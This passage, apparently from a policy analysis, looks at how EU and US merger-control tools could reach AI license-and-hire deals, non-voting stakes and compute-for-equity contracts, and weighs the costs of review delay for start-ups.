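Bringing license-and-hire deals under review may require only a new rule. The Act also covers "assets" but does not define the word, which leaves the FTC room to interpret it. In 2013, the FTC required drug companies to report certain exclusive patent licenses even when the patent owner kept limited rights, such as the right to manufacture. The pharmaceutical industry sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2015.

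A rule for AI would have to go further, because Groq's license to Nvidia was not exclusive. The FTC could argue that a license, a payment to the start-up and the departure of most of its engineers together transfer much of what an exclusive license would. The FTC would also have to show that the rule's benefits justified its cost, which is the point it lost on in Texas. Its chairman, Ferguson, has suggested guidance instead. Guidance would be faster to write and easier to correct, but companies could ignore it if they thought a court would disagree.

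The agencies are also planning guidance on collaboration between competitors, to replace the 2000 guidelines they withdrew in December 2024. Under those guidelines, they treated a collaboration like a merger if, among other conditions, it ended all competition between the participants in a market and was likely to last a long time, usually ten years. Microsoft and OpenAI's partnership would not have met that test because the two companies still compete. New guidance could help with compute-for-equity deals between competitors by explaining when exclusive terms or shared information make such a partnership unlawful, but it would not require anyone to report these deals.

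A stricter bill, the Platform Competition and Opportunity Act, would have made the largest online platforms prove that an acquisition did not harm competition. A House committee approved it in 2021, but it never became law. It covered purchases of any part of a target's stock, subject to exemptions. It would not have applied to Nvidia, which sells chips and does not run the kind of online platform the bill covered.

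The table shows which kinds of deal each European and American tool would reach.

| Tool | Non-voting stake | License with hiring | Supply contract with equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Only alongside a notifiable merger | Only if already notifiable | Only alongside a notifiable merger |
| Italian-style call-in | Only with control | Yes, if it transfers a business | Only with control |
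| German or Austrian deal value | Generally from 25%, with local operations | Yes, with local operations | Generally from 25%, with local operations |
| Digital Markets Act | Only with control | Report by gatekeepers, if it counts as a merger | Only with control |
| 2014 EU plan | From 20%, or from 5% with added rights | No, unless it includes a stake | Same as for a stake |
| US rule redefining assets | No | Yes | No |
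| US law covering non-voting shares | Yes, above the dollar threshold | No | Yes, for the shares |

### Delay and the cost of harmless reviews

Most of the deals brought in by wider review would be harmless. Over the past ten years, the Commission has approved more than 99 percent of the mergers it reviewed and cleared 95 percent without conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026). If the same rates applied to 100 additional AI deals, the companies in about 95 of them would pay for lawyers and wait for permission, then proceed as planned.

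The approval rate does not show how many harmful deals review prevents, because companies may abandon a doubtful plan before notifying the Commission. The Commission might also be approving too many deals. In *Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation*, published by the European consumer organization BEUC, Barbini and Renié (2026) argue that mergers have on average reduced innovation and raised markups. An average across all mergers is weak evidence about a particular AI investment, which may create capacity instead of combining two existing businesses.

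Delay is a more serious problem for start-ups that are short of cash. Nvidia needed about eight months to complete the Run:ai purchase, while Poolside said it had six weeks to raise the money for its chip cluster. Requiring only a short notice, like the one planned in 2014, would reduce the wait. Under EU law, the Commission can also let a deal close early in exceptional cases, though a start-up would have to apply and could not count on a quick answer.

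### Fewer buyers for start-ups

Investors often fund start-ups in the hope of selling them to a larger company. If regulators make those sales harder, investors may provide less early funding. In *The Startup Test for EU Merger Control* (2026), the lobby group Allied for Startups welcomes the Commission's recognition that mergers can help start-ups grow and bring their inventions to market.

The size of this effect depends on whether anyone else would buy the company. Suppose a start-up has a $1 billion offer from a large platform and a $700 million offer from a smaller firm. If there is a 10 percent chance that regulators block the first sale, and the second offer would still be open if they did, the expected price is $970 million, 3 percent below the platform's offer. If there is no other buyer and the company would be worthless without a sale, the expected price is 10 percent below that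 offer.

Delay can cost about as much. At a discount rate of 15 percent a year, $1 billion paid eight months late is worth about $911 million today. A founder worried about exits therefore has good reason to want a quick decision, even if the deal is unlikely to be blocked.

Supporters of wider review can reply that a high price may include payment for ending competition, and society has no reason to protect that part of the price. The innovation shield may also make smaller buyers more attractive by making their bids more certain. This helps only if those buyers have enough money, and few companies could have matched Nvidia's $17 billion for Groq.

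### Hiring and ordinary contracts

Engineers could lose job offers if their new employer had to wait for merger clearance. This would be especially unfair to employees who had no part in negotiating a license or a payment to investors. A rule based only on the number of people hired would also discourage companies from recruiting after a competitor's layoffs.

A narrower rule could apply only when the new employer also pays the old one a large sum and takes most of a research team. It would exempt ordinary recruitment but probably still cover the Inflection and Groq deals. Companies might respond by paying the staff or investors directly, so the rule would have to count those payments too. Review could sometimes help workers, since the Commission's draft also covers mergers that reduce competition between employers and hold down wages.

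The main difficulty with cloud contracts is distinguishing ordinary purchases from deals that need review. AI developers constantly change their orders for chips and data center capacity. If every large change required approval, a developer might have to leave chips unused while officials studied the contract. Requiring approval only when the supplier also makes a new equity investment would avoid most of these delays, but suppliers could then gain influence through exclusive terms and loans without buying shares.

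Jones Day's *The Draft Revised EU Merger Guidelines* (2026) says that investors may already need to map their overlapping holdings early in a deal. That could be expensive for a fund with small stakes in hundreds of companies. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have far fewer large AI investments to track and negotiated the terms themselves, so a short report on each would add little to the cost of a multibillion-dollar deal.
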